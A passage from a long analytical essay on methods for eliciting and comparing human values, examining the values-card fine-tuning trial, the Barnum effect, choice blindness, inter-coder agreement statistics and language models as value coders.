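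If most readers of this version also said that the narrator had become wiser, that would show that GPT-4 can write a persuasive story in either direction. If they rejected it while others approved of the original, the arrow would have much better support. Neither write-up reports such a test. Voters could reject a story, and the team dropped two candidate arrows because voters disagreed too much about them, but that doesn't show how voters would have answered if GPT-4 had argued for the opposite change.

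The team knew about the risk before the trial, when *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* warned that a chatbot might "lead the witness" when it helps people put their values into words. Afterwards, Klingefjord and colleagues listed the stories as a source of model bias and called for more work on how far a convincing story can sway voters. *OpenAI x DFT* describes the right test, though for a future system. Before a superintelligent AI could propose new values, the team would need to ensure that it can't produce good-sounding moral reasoning for just any change. The same worry applies to GPT-4, which helped select the pairs of values and then wrote the case for each change.

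Klingefjord and colleagues defend the stories as a form of deliberation. Voters see the reasoning for a change before they judge it, and 70.3% of participants agreed that they had learned something about other people's values. That learning is an advantage over a vote alone. But in most deliberation someone also argues for the other side, and here no one argued for the discipline card.

The researchers suggest that real stories from users' chats could one day replace the ones GPT-4 invented. This would introduce a new bias. People who have changed their values usually think they were right to, so nearly every real story would also favour the change it describes. Researchers would still need stories from people whose values had changed in the opposite direction.

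Some of the agreement comes from excluding questions where one group must win and another lose. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* explains that the method isn't meant for such questions and that several steps filter them out. Participants are interviewed about their personal values instead of a group's goals, they vote on what is wise, and the stories presuppose that one value can include or balance another. The team considers this filtering acceptable if most problems have a solution that both sides can welcome.

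That may be true of much everyday advice. But if Walter and Denise disagree about whether ChatGPT should tell the girl where the nearest clinic is, their disagreement can't count against convergence, because they never vote on that question. The team hoped that conflicts between groups would show up as cycles in the graph. But if the two parties voted in opposite directions on the same pair of values, the rule about contested arrows would leave no arrow between them, and so no cycle to show the conflict.

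All the participants were American, so Republicans and Democrats might both prefer curiosity to discipline simply because American schools and parenting books encourage that preference. Their agreement can't show whether parents in other countries would vote the same way.

### Two descriptions of the 89%

To find the winning values, the researchers used PageRank, an algorithm for ranking web pages by the links that lead to them. In the moral graph, a card ranks higher when an arrow reaches it from a card that itself ranks highly. *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning* gives the reasoning behind this. If Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's, then Alice's vote might reasonably count for Carla's value too.

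A card can therefore win without much direct support. Among the 60 participants who mentioned having had or considered an abortion, the most common value was "Informed Autonomy", mentioned in 22% of their interviews (about 13). As more votes came in, this card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly in a count of direct votes. Klingefjord and colleagues take the rise as a sign that the method finds expertise. But Alice has never compared her own value with Carla's, and might not accept the result if she did.

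Klingefjord and colleagues report that 89% of participants were content with the outcome, which seems to settle the question. To get this figure, they showed participants their own value and two neighbours from the finished graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and asked whether the participant's value had ended up in a fair position.

An appendix describes the finding differently. In that account, the researchers asked people whose value had ranked as less wise whether they endorsed the winning value "ahead of their own", and in 89% of cases they did. The appendix refers back to the section with the fairness question, so this is almost certainly the same result.

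The question supports only the first description, since a defeated candidate can call an election fair without wishing they had voted for the winner. The neighbouring value judged wiser is only one arrow away and needn't be the winning value. Most people would also find it easier to call their value's position fair when the screen shows another value below it.

Klingefjord and colleagues rely on the stronger description elsewhere. They argue that people could check the moral reasoning of a more capable AI, partly because participants endorsed values that others had judged wiser than theirs. They also cite the fairness result to support passing votes along the arrows, at least for one step. Both arguments depend on people accepting the wiser value. The researchers could easily have tested this by showing each participant the two cards and asking which one ChatGPT should use.

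*OpenAI x DFT* also asked participants whether they had gained respect for the other participants on seeing their values. The summary at the top reports that 75% gained substantial respect for people across the political divide. But a Democrat who admired "Igniting Curiosity" could truthfully say yes without knowing whether a Republican had written it.

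## Whether people can tell their own value from someone else's

The values-card results depend on people saying yes to texts GPT-4 wrote. In a recognition test, a yes is good evidence only if the person would have said no to a text about somebody else, and psychologists have known since the 1940s that people often say yes to both.

### One sketch for 39 students

A night-club graphologist once offered to analyze the psychologist Bertram Forer's handwriting. He told Forer that graphology was scientific because his clients confirmed his readings. Forer answered that a psychologist could get the same confirmation blindfolded, and an experiment in his introductory psychology class supported his claim.

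*The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (Forer, 1949) describes how 39 students filled in a questionnaire about such things as hobbies, reading and secret ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with his or her name on it. There was a quiz that day, so Forer could seat the students two places apart, and nobody noticed that the sketches were identical. The 13 statements in the sketch included "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself," and Forer had taken most of them from a newsstand astrology book.

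The students rated from 0 to 5 how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics, and 34 of the 39 gave it a 4 or a 5. On average, they marked 10.2 of the 13 statements as true of themselves. They rated the questionnaire even higher, with only one student giving it less than a 4. The most sceptical student accepted five statements and gave the sketch a 2, but still gave the questionnaire a 4.

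The students read the statements critically. Thirty-eight agreed that they tended to criticise themselves, but only 12 agreed that some of their aspirations were pretty unrealistic. Their doubts had little effect on their overall ratings, and some called the sketch perfect after accepting only eight statements. Forer concluded that overall judgements are more misleading than judgements of single statements. The values-card trial asked for an overall judgement, although participants could easily have said yes or no to each attentional policy.

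The students weren't really wrong, since most people do criticise themselves. Forer objected that a statement true of nearly everyone can't distinguish one person from another, and a card like "Inspiring Discipline" has the same problem. He thought people differ less in which traits they have than in how strong and how important those traits are.

### What makes a description easier to accept

Psychologists call this the Barnum effect. *The 'Barnum Effect' in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reviews the studies that followed Forer's.

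People are more likely to accept a description of themselves if it is favourable or if they are told that it is specifically about them. In a 1972 experiment, Snyder and Larson told one group that a general description had been derived specifically for them, and another group that it was generally true of people. The first group rated it as more accurate, and most later experiments had the same result. Both conditions apply to values cards, which people receive at the end of a personal interview and which usually describe something they would be pleased to care about.

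People accepted general descriptions of themselves from inexperienced students about as readily as from professional psychologists. According to Dickson and Kelly, the tester's status made a difference mainly when the description was unfavourable. It also made no significant difference whether the profile was handwritten or printed by a computer. But these results may not carry over to a chatbot, because the 1970s printouts didn't follow a ten-minute conversation about the person's life.

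Harris and Greene gave people a general profile, a profile based on their own scores in a personality test, and a profile that reversed those scores. People rated the general profile as more accurate than the one based on their own scores. A values-card interviewer that tried to maximise approval could therefore write worse cards. It would learn to leave out the specific items that distinguish Ruth from Tom, because someone might reject them.

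People also rated the general profile as less individual than the real one. In an earlier study by Greene, students called a general profile accurate but said it would fit their classmates just as well. Researchers who use values cards could similarly ask people whether a card would also fit most people they know. This check is imperfect, because when other researchers had people rate a general profile both for themselves and for people in general, they usually thought it was truer of themselves.

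People can sometimes pick out their own profile when they have another to compare it with. Greene and colleagues gave students their real personality profile and its reverse. Older students could reliably tell which was theirs. One small group of second-year students couldn't, but a second group could, by a modest margin. These results are encouraging, but the reverse of a person's profile should be about the easiest wrong profile to reject.

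### Answers turned upside down

Forer's students accepted statements that were mostly true of them. A Swedish study, *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012), tested whether people would accept the opposite of what they had just said. The researchers recruited 160 people walking through a park and gave each of them a clipboard with 12 moral statements to rate from 1 (complete disagreement) to 9 (complete agreement). About half the participants rated general principles, and the rest rated issues then in the Swedish news.

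The clipboard let the experimenters secretly reverse some of the statements participants had rated. These statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded that page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck to a patch of stronger glue and came off the page. This exposed the same statements with their meaning reversed, next to the participants' own ratings. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now seemed to have agreed that it should be permitted to.

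The experimenter then asked participants to read aloud and explain three of their answers, two of which had been reversed. Participants accepted slightly more than half of the reversals, and 69% accepted at least one. Hall and colleagues counted corrections generously, including cases where participants said only at the very end, after seeing how the trick worked, that something had felt wrong.

Many participants also defended the reversed answer. Three raters read transcripts of the explanations without knowing the original answers. More than half of the participants (53%) argued at least once for the opposite of their original position, clearly enough that all three raters agreed on it. Psychologists call this failure to notice a switched choice "choice blindness".

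Participants were more likely to correct a reversed statement if they had stronger views on it. Even when they had chosen 1 or 9, the ends of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. People who said they held strong moral opinions in general did no better than anyone else. Politically active participants noticed more of the reversals if they had rated current issues rather than general principles.

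The participants had good reason to trust the sheet, because the marks on it were their own. Someone who finishes a values-card interview is in a similar position. If the chatbot tells Tom that "Honest Exchange" sums up what he just said, he may accept the card because he trusts the summary, even though he has never worried about precise phrasing. Researchers could check this by showing people cards without saying whose interview each one came from.

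But people can reverse an opinion without changing their values. A woman who cares about both privacy and protection from terrorism can argue sincerely for either side of the surveillance debate, and the trick may only change which concern she mentions. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people lose track of their opinions than that they would accept someone else's list of attentional policies as their own. Hall and colleagues were reluctant to conclude that their participants had no real attitudes, because that would mean half of Sweden had no opinion on the country's most visible moral issues.

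### Politeness and inattention

In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (2013), Hall, Strandberg and colleagues altered voters' answers to a political survey during a Swedish election campaign. The voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and 92% of them endorsed the altered overall score. An American study, *Depolarizing American voters*, found Democrats and Republicans equally susceptible to false feedback about their attitudes.

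*Is the Emotional Dog Blind to Its Choices* (Vranka and Bahník, 2016) found no evidence that a gut reaction helps people reject a false version of their own moral judgment. Participants judged whether various acts were wrong and later reread some of the descriptions. Half of them saw a false version of their answer while rereading. The others saw it only afterwards, when they had had a chance to react to the act again. Vranka and Bahník expected the second group to reject more of the false answers, but found no difference.

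Hall and colleagues argue against the possibility that participants noticed the change but were too polite to mention it. They say that correcting an answer was easy, because everyone has ticked a wrong box at some time. The experimenters also stayed neutral, and at the end they asked increasingly direct questions about whether anything had seemed odd. Most participants who hadn't reported a change seemed surprised to learn of it.

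Surprise is easy to fake, so a later experiment provides better evidence. In *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) reversed some of 140 people's political answers, and the participants corrected only half of the changes. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes were still shifted toward the altered answers. Someone who had played along out of politeness would have had little reason to keep the new opinion for a week.

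Pupil size might reveal people who notice a change but don't report it. A thesis on choice blindness, *Observing and manipulating preferences in real time*, compared participants' eye movements and pupils when they did and didn't detect false feedback, and found objective markers of detection. Researchers in Tübingen and Zurich used the same kind of measurement to look for unreported detection. The subtitle of their paper, *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), mentions evidence of "covert detection". If they are right, the published rates overstate how often people are unaware of a switch.

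Inattention probably explains some of the original ratings, since people filling in a form in a park may misread a statement. It is a weaker explanation for missing the reversal later, because participants had to miss it twice, first when they read the reversed statement aloud and again when the experimenter repeated it as a question, such as "so you do agree that" the government may monitor e-mail.

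If Tom accepts a card in a recognition test to be polite, we learn as little about his values as if he had failed to notice that the card was wrong. Letting people answer in private would help with politeness, but inattention calls for a test in which they have to compare several texts.

### A profile drawn from a month of chat

A more recent study, *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, 2026), did ask people to compare texts and profiles without knowing where they came from. Its 20 participants exchanged messages for about a month with "Day", a chatbot that behaved like a friend and ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. They also filled in a 57-item questionnaire by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, which measures how important each of 19 values is to a person. A model then answered the same questionnaire on each participant's behalf, based only on the chats.

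Each participant saw the two profiles as unlabelled charts and chose the one that better represented their values. Fifteen (75%) preferred the profile from their own questionnaire answers, and five (25%) preferred the one the model had inferred. If all 20 had chosen at random, at least 15 would have picked the questionnaire profile about 2% of the time. The preference is probably real, but 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks, are too few to show how large it is.

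Both charts were supposed to describe the same person, so this comparison doesn't test whether people can tell their own values from someone else's. People who chose the questionnaire profile were also agreeing with their own earlier answers. Some who preferred the model's version had plausible reasons. One had misread some questions, and another said that Koreans tend to choose the middle of a scale, while the model's answers for her were more opinionated.

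In two further comparisons, Yun and colleagues paired each of a participant's profiles with its opposite, which was meant to be wrong. In another task, each participant rated unlabelled answers from four AI personas to five questions, including three the participant had written. One persona used the participant's chats, one used their questionnaire results, one had random values, and one was designed to be the participant's opposite.

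On the participants' own questions, answers based on chats averaged 4.83 out of 6 for being "like me", and answers based on the questionnaire averaged 4.62. The opposite persona averaged only 2.27, so the participants clearly weren't accepting everything. But the persona with random values still averaged 3.70, slightly above the middle of the scale. Some participants gave it middling scores because its answers were nice or general, much as Forer's students might have done.

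The scores also mix reactions to an answer's content with reactions to its style. A participant could agree with what an answer said but reject it because of its slang, and many of the comments were about style. Comparing charts avoids this problem because charts don't convey tone.

Nobody in the study saw another participant's profile. This is an important gap, because the exact opposite of one's own profile is far easier to reject than a real person's. The participants were all in their twenties and had all agreed to spend a month texting a chatbot, so any two of them may well have had similar values. Yun and colleagues had 20 profiles, so they could have shown each participant their own mixed with a few of the others, with permission, and counted how often people picked their own.

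The interviews also contain a case of something like choice blindness. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6. The model gave it 2 because he had never talked about it. When he read the model's explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." He may have learned something about himself, or he may have given up his own answer because the explanation was fluent. Others kept their own ratings. The model gave one woman a 6 for avoiding shame because she had told the chatbot that she felt embarrassed to exist, but she kept her 3 and said that she didn't really care what other people thought of her.

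### What a decoy adds

A simple calculation shows how much decoys, texts that shouldn't match the person, would add to a test like the values-card trial.

Suppose that 200 people each see a values card. For 100 of them, the card states a value they hold, and for the other 100 it doesn't, so before anyone answers, the chance that a given person has a matching card is 50%. Suppose also that 95 of the 100 people with a matching card accept it, the same rate at which participants in the values-card trial accepted merged cards.

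If 90 of the people with a decoy also accept it, there are 185 acceptances, of which 95 are correct. The chance that a person who says yes really holds the value is then 95/185, or 51%, so the researchers learn almost nothing from a yes. If only 40 people accept the decoy, there are 135 acceptances, and the chance rises to 95/135, or 70%. For a yes to be right 95% of the time, no more than 5 of the 100 people could accept the decoy.

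The same reasoning can be used to estimate how many merges were right. In the values-card trial, the 95% acceptance rate covered all the merged cards, whether or not GPT-4 had been right to merge them. Suppose everyone with a correct card accepted it. If people with a wrong card accepted it 90% of the time, half of the merges were wrong, because the average of 100% and 90% is 95%. If people accepted wrong cards only 40% of the time, about 8% of the merges were wrong. The reported figure fits both cases equally well, and a few dozen decoys would have done much to distinguish them.

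The result depends heavily on the choice of decoy. Hardly anyone would accept a card about deceiving people for fun, so a low acceptance rate would prove little. Another participant's card on the same question is a much better test, but some of these cards will happen to fit the person who receives them. If Ruth receives a card from a stranger who also worries about being misread, she is right to accept it, even though the researchers would count her answer as an error.

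A third option is to take the person's own card and change one item. Ruth's altered card might keep the items about misreadings and precise phrasing, but have "moments when a firm last word will settle the matter" in place of openings for the other person to reply. If she accepts that card too, she was probably responding to the gist of the original. Such decoys most resemble the mistakes that merging is likely to make, since GPT-4 merges cards that already look alike.

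### Making people choose

Decoys measure how often people accept too much. Q methodology, which psychologists have used since the 1930s, prevents this by making participants rank statements against each other. They sort the statements into columns from lowest to highest priority, and each column has a fixed number of places, so they have to move one statement down to move another up.

In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had 35 people sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, to compare with language models. The highest and lowest columns each held 8 statements and the middle column held 28, so someone who approved of all 140 could still put only 8 in the highest column.

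This fits Forer's view that people differ mainly in how much weight they give to things they share. If his students had been asked to pick only the three of his 13 statements that were most like them, their choices would probably have differed, and the identical sketches would have been much less convincing.

The researchers then correlated whole sorts to group people who had arranged the statements similarly. They found three shared viewpoints, which they called "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability", defined by the sorts of 22, 8 and 5 people respectively. The viewpoints hardly changed when the researchers repeated the analysis leaving out one participant at a time. This is reassuring for such a small sample, although Zheng and colleagues caution that other people, languages or statements might produce different viewpoints.

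Forced sorting can misrepresent what people value. If Ruth cares deeply about 12 of the statements, she has to leave at least 4 of them out of the top column. Her friend may care about the same 12 and leave out a different 4. A researcher who looked only at their top columns would find differences that neither woman would recognise. Putting a statement in the lowest column doesn't necessarily mean rejecting it, because a person who approves of everything still has to put 8 statements there.

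The method is also better at comparing priorities than at comparing what people attend to. If Ruth and Tom both put a statement about honesty in the top column, the analysis would count this as agreement, even if they were attending to different things. Zheng and colleagues did ask each participant to explain, in a sentence or two, every statement in the highest and lowest columns, which makes 16 explanations per person and 560 in all. These could reveal the difference, since Ruth would presumably write about the listener and Tom about himself, but someone else would have to read both explanations and decide whether they expressed the same value.

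## Whether independent coders find the same value in a text

People may accept their own values card out of politeness, trust or haste, but a stranger has less reason to accept it. In a coding study, several coders label the same texts without conferring, and researchers compare the labels. If several coders mark an argument for publishing ministers' tax returns as an appeal to honesty, the label probably reflects something in the text.

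### Correcting for chance

Two coders can agree about most texts but rarely find a value in the same ones. Suppose they read 100 short texts and each marks honesty in 10. Both mark it in 4 texts, each marks it in 6 that the other doesn't, and neither marks it in the remaining 84. They agree on 88% of the texts, but 84 of those 88 agreements are about texts where neither found honesty. They agree on only 4 of the 16 texts where at least one of them found it.

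Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this. It compares the coders' actual disagreement with the disagreement that would arise if somebody shuffled all their labels and dealt them out at random:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

The coders disagree on 12 of the 100 texts, so the observed disagreement is 0.12. The expected disagreement is the chance that two labels drawn at random from all 200, of which 20 are "yes" and 180 are "no", will differ. That chance is 2 × 20/200 × 180/199, or about 0.181. Alpha is therefore 1 − 0.12/0.181, or about 0.34. Alpha would be 1 if the coders agreed perfectly and 0 if their labels matched no more often than shuffled ones.

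The correction matters most for rare values. Suppose the second coder marks nothing. Raw agreement rises to 90%, because the coders now disagree only about the 10 texts the first coder marked, but alpha drops to about −0.05. If honesty were common enough that each coder marked it in 50 texts, the original 88% agreement would give an alpha of about 0.76.

### Three coders and 54 values

The best-known attempt to code values on a large scale began with *Identifying the Human Values behind Arguments* (Kiesel, Alshomary and colleagues, 2022), which collected human labels to train programs to detect the values an argument appeals to. Three crowdworkers in the United States read each of 5,270 short arguments and answered a yes-or-no question about each of 54 values, most of them from a list by Schwartz. For example, one argument supports austerity because it would reduce the country's deficit,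 and its final labels are having no debts, having a stable society and being responsible.

For each value, the coders imagined asking the speaker "Why is that good?" and judged whether the answer might be, for instance, "Because it is good to be honest." Coders may interpret "might" differently, with one accepting any motive the speaker could plausibly have and another accepting only the obvious one. The instructions reduced this variation a little by stating that one to five values were typical and that coders should avoid marking more than ten.

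Alpha averaged 0.49 across the values. At that level, two coders who each mark a value in 10 of 100 arguments would agree on only five or six of them, though that is far more than they would by chance.

Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the difficulty of handling 54 values at once, and say that coders sometimes confused values despite the descriptions. Coders spent an average of 2 minutes and 40 seconds on an argument, or about three seconds per value, which probably added to the disagreement. Some of the values are also very similar, such as "be compliant" and "be behaving properly". Two coders could understand an argument in the same way but choose different labels, and the coding would then show a difference in interpretation that didn't exist.

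To turn three sets of answers into one, the researchers used MACE, a program that estimates how reliable each coder is and gives more weight to the reliable ones. MACE left 48 arguments with more than ten values each, and the researchers cut these by hand to the five to seven most common. Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues (2023) used the same questions and program to extend the collection to 9,324 arguments in *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments*. They also checked 727 arguments themselves, including those where MACE's result was close to undecided, and changed labels where they thought it necessary.

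Training a program requires a single answer, but the final labels don't show whether all three coders saw a value or were divided over it. Weighting coders by reliability can also penalise an unusual reader. If Tom coded a set of texts alongside two people who think about honesty as Ruth does, he would often be outvoted, and a program that measures reliability by agreement with the other coders would give his answers less weight.

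All the coders lived in the United States, while some of the arguments came from China, India, Africa and a classic collection of Islamic texts. Kiesel and colleagues warn that coders may misread the values implied in a text from another culture. If three coders misread a Chinese argument in the same way, their shared error would count as perfect agreement in the calculation of alpha.

### Readers who see different values in one post

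Social media posts are harder to code than arguments because many don't argue for anything. In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) collected 5,211 posts from the feeds of American users of X and recruited 1,079 other Americans to rate them. Each rater took a short training course and a test, then rated 30 posts from 0 to 6 for how strongly each post expressed each of 19 values.

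The point of one post was that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it saw a strong concern for equality, and nobody saw tradition. But some raters took the post as a reminder to be humble about judging strangers, while others saw little or no humility in it.

Epstein and colleagues measured agreement with a rank correlation, which is 1 if two people put the 19 values in the same order for a post and around 0 if their orders are unrelated. The correlation averaged 0.201 between two raters and 0.260 between each rater and the average of everyone else who had rated the post. Averaging therefore brought out some agreement in how people read the posts, but not much, even though the raters had just passed a test on what the values meant.

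These figures make the agreement look worse than it was, as Epstein and colleagues acknowledge. One rater might find a trace of humility in a post and give it a 1, while another finds a trace of caring and gives that a 1, and both give everything else a 0. They differ by one point on two of the 19 values, yet their correlation is slightly below zero. If both give 0 to everything, they agree perfectly, but the correlation is undefined and the post drops out of the average. For the same reason, comparing 0.201 with the 0.49 from the argument study does not show that posts are less than half as clear as arguments.

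A typical rater differed from the rest of the group by 1.1 points on the seven-point scale. The gap was widest for caring and humility, at 1.6 points, and narrowest for personal security, at 0.4. But the scores for personal security may be close only because few posts had anything to do with it. If so, most raters usually gave it a 0, and the small gap is misleading in the same way as the 88% in the example above.

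For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement, stimulation and societal security, how strongly raters held the value predicted how they would label a post. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people may project their own values onto what they read. A coder who cares a lot about achievement might then find it in two strangers' cards and wrongly call them a match, and a second coder with the same priorities would agree.

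### What disagreement can reveal about a text

Kiesel and colleagues hoped that better training would reduce disagreement between coders, but Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues (2025), in *Will Annotators Disagree?*, treat that disagreement as information worth keeping. They went back to the individual answers in the argument collection, as they were before the researchers combined them. Two coders gave different but plausible readings of an argument that favours a multi-party system because it would bring fresh ideas forward. One connected it with universalism, perhaps because such a system gives everyone an equal chance. The other connected it with achievement and personal security, perhaps because more parties might solve more problems.

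Homayounirad and colleagues trained models to predict from an argument's text alone whether four coders would disagree about a given value. The best model scored 0.80 on F1, a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.51 for random guessing. If the coders had disagreed only because of random mistakes, the models could not have predicted the disagreements from the text.

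Some of the disagreement may still be careless, because a convoluted argument may produce careless answers as reliably as honest differences of interpretation. Homayounirad and colleagues accept that the two are hard to separate. Some of the models' success may also come from working out which values were relevant at all, since coders rarely disagree about wealth in an argument that has nothing to do with money.

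*Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), a study of the morals of stories, also links coders' disagreement to the texts. Coders often disagreed about morals that could plausibly evoke more than one value, such as those about inner conflict. They seemed to agree most when the value was named outright in the moral, as with cooperation or sacrifice.

A much smaller study, *Taking a SEAT* (Dobrinoiu, Marcu and colleagues, 2025), found almost no agreement on values. Five people labelled 50 comments about energy policy written by residents of a Dutch municipality. Their Fleiss' kappa, another measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was 0.51 for a comment's topic, such as energy independence, 0.17 for how positive or negative the comment was, and 0.01 for the values in it, or why the topic mattered to the resident.

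Part of that gap probably comes from the task. The coders could choose several values and several emotions for each comment, and agreement on emotions was also close to zero. But their value labels weren't random, since a language model predicted a coder's labels better after seeing how that coder had labelled the topic, argument, emotion and tone of ten comments. Its average F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.35. Five coders are too few to show how far this holds, but it fits the finding that how people interpret a text depends partly on the reader.

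Disagreement among readers about which value a card expresses is a reason to be careful about merging it with another. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that moderators of public debates could use predicted disagreement to decide when to ask a participant another question. A values-card chatbot could do the same before looking for a matching card, for example when a card is as general as "Inspiring Discipline."

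### Models as coders

Human coders are slow and expensive, so researchers increasingly use language models instead. In the values-card trial, GPT-4 was the only coder deciding which cards to merge.

Models can substitute reasonably well for human readers. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which covers many kinds of labelling besides values, compared 13 models with human coders. In the studies where humans agreed reasonably well, the models' agreement with a human whose answers had been set aside was about 0.89 on clear texts but only 0.66 on texts that divided the other humans. The models had trouble with the same texts as people did, which suggests that the texts or the instructions often caused the difficulty.

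Epstein and colleagues tested how closely GPT-4o's ratings of values in social media posts matched those of individual people. Without extra training, the model had an average correlation of 0.165 with individual raters, lower than the raters had with one another. After training on posts that people had rated alike, it reached 0.294. A version that also used a rater's answers to 25 calibration questions reached 0.334. This version did best because it predicted which values a particular person would see in a post, rather than a single correct answer for everyone.

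In *Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (July 2026), Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues studied the mistakes language models make when identifying values in text. They gave 20 models 1,000 short Russian texts and asked which of ten values each text most clearly expressed. The models' first choice matched the reference label 68.3% of the time, and the label was among their top three 89.2% of the time. The best model, Gemma-4-26B, matched the label with its first choice 86% of the time.

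"Right" here means matching the reference labels, which also came from models. Two other models labelled a large pool of texts, and the researchers kept only texts on which both agreed, choosing the highest-scoring ones for each value, so these texts should have been unusually clear. Yet when two people labelled each text independently, they chose the same value only 62.4% of the time, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.58. At least one of the two supported the reference label for 95% of the texts, and both did for 61%.

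Eight confusions between values recurred across the models. In the largest, the models read universalism (concern for all people and for nature) as benevolence (concern for people close to oneself) 29.5% of the time, but made the opposite mistake only 2.9% of the time. For example, a model could read a demand for equal access to something as charity. All eight confusions remained when the researchers looked only at texts where both humans had confirmed the label.

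Errors that run in one direction are a particular problem for merging. If a model tends to read concern for everyone as concern for one's own circle, it may group a person who wants fair treatment for strangers with one who looks after her neighbours. Having a second model check the merge might not help, because it may well have the same tendency.

When coders share mistakes, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose two coders each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the texts and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree, they are right 94% of the time (64 out of 68). If they make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every text and have a perfect alpha, but they are right only 80% of the time.

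The results from Chetvergov and colleagues suggest that models fall between these extremes. For 23 of the 100 universalism texts, at least half of the models answered benevolence. If each model had made that mistake independently 29.5% of the time, this would have happened with only about 4 texts. Some of the 23 may have had a doubtful reference label, so the models may not have been wrong about them, but ten models giving the same answer still don't amount to ten independent readings.

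Developers train their models on much of the same text, so some overlap in the models' errors is expected, and mixing model families may not remove it. Models from different families had error profiles about as similar as models from the same family, with average similarities of 0.62 and 0.63 on a scale where 1 means identical proportions of each error. Individual models still differed: one read universalism as benevolence in 80% of cases, while Gemma-4-26B had fairly low rates of most of the shared confusions. Researchers would need to compare each model with people on the same kind of text before trusting agreement between models.

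### Agreement about a text and agreement between its authors

High agreement between varied, independent coders would establish that readers interpret a text in the same way. Comparing people through their texts requires this consistency, but it doesn't establish that two writers hold the same value.

In the argument collection, a label means that an argument appeals to a value, not that the writer holds it. Most of the arguments come from an earlier project in which crowdworkers had to write one argument for a position and one against it, so the values the coders found can't have been the writer's convictions in both cases.

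Even if the authors are sincere, the labels may be too broad. Every coder could label both Ruth's text and Tom's text "be honest", even though Ruth and Tom attend to different things.

Narrower labels, such as "correcting false impressions" and "refusing to pretend", would separate them, but coders would also have more neighbouring labels to confuse. In the Russian study, about half of the models' mistakes were between values adjacent in Schwartz's scheme, roughly twice the share expected by chance. A finer set of labels might well lower agreement, even though it described people better.

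Low agreement among coders also doesn't prove that authors hold different values. Ruth's friend may share Ruth's value but describe it in one hurried sentence that five coders each interpret differently.

### Comparing cards in pairs

In all these studies, coders labeled one text at a time. To check the merging of values cards, coders would need to read two cards from different people and judge whether both state the same value. Epstein and colleagues suggest extending their work on disagreement to values gathered with Klingefjord and colleagues' method, and pairs of cards would be a good place to start.

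The coders would compare cards GPT-4 wrote before it looked for a match. If the discarded cards are gone, the researchers could generate new ones from the interview transcripts. They might choose 100 pairs that GPT-4 had merged, 100 that it had kept apart despite similar wording, and 100 random pairs from the same question. Each merged pair should come from two people with the same canonical card, because GPT-4 may never have compared their original cards directly.

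Coders would see only the lists of attentional policies, without titles, and wouldn't know which pairs GPT-4 had merged. They would judge whether people following the two lists would attend to exactly the same things, which is the question in the merging criteria. If they said no, they would point to the item that decided it. This would show whether two coders who disagreed had read the lists differently or one was only stricter about how much difference to allow.

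Five coders per pair would be reasonable, and they should differ in religion, politics and their own values, because raters' values affected how they read posts. Models could code pairs too, but the researchers should compare each model with the human panel and not count agreement among models as support. A few pairs with a known answer, such as a card and a paraphrase of it, would reveal coders who weren't paying attention.

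The researchers would first calculate alpha to see whether the coders agreed. If they didn't, the criterion would be too vague to apply from the text, and the figure of 85 cards would mostly reflect GPT-4's arbitrary cutoff between same and different values. If they did, the researchers could estimate false matches from the coders' verdicts on the pairs GPT-4 had merged, and false differences from their verdicts on the pairs it had kept apart.

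A study of this size could narrow down how many merges are wrong. Participants' 95% approval of the merged cards is compatible with half of the merges being wrong, or only 8%. If most coders judged 80 of the 100 merged pairs to be the same, the true share of correct merges would probably lie between 71% and 87%, which would rule out both possibilities.

The cards could still mislead the coders, because GPT-4 wrote all of them and its phrasing may make two people sound more alike than they did in their interviews. A second panel should therefore compare the interview transcripts for the same pairs. Coders who read only the card "Religious Adherence" would miss the limit that the Christian participant put on that value in the interview.

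Neither panel could decide some pairs, because no reader can tell whether Ruth's friend left an item off her list by mistake or on purpose if the item never came up in her interview. The coders' notes would at least identify the item, so the researchers could go back and ask her.

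## Whether a value questionnaire measures the same thing in every country

Survey researchers give everyone the same questions and compare the answers as numbers, so they rarely have to interpret what people write about their values. But Swedes and Greeks could give the same average answer to a question about tradition without valuing tradition equally, because they read the question in different languages and may differ in how readily they agree with anything. Researchers therefore test for measurement invariance, which means that questionnaire items relate to the underlying value in the same way in every group.

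### Portraits instead of value words

Much of this research uses a theory by Schwartz, whose values also appeared in the argument collection and in the study with the chatbot "Day". Schwartz defines values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and guide people's lives. His 1992 theory lists ten: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. He arranges them in a circle, where neighbours such as tradition and conformity are easy to pursue together, while values on opposite sides, such as stimulation and security, tend to conflict. Because the motives blend into one another around the circle, researchers can also divide it more finely, and a later version of the theory has 19 values.

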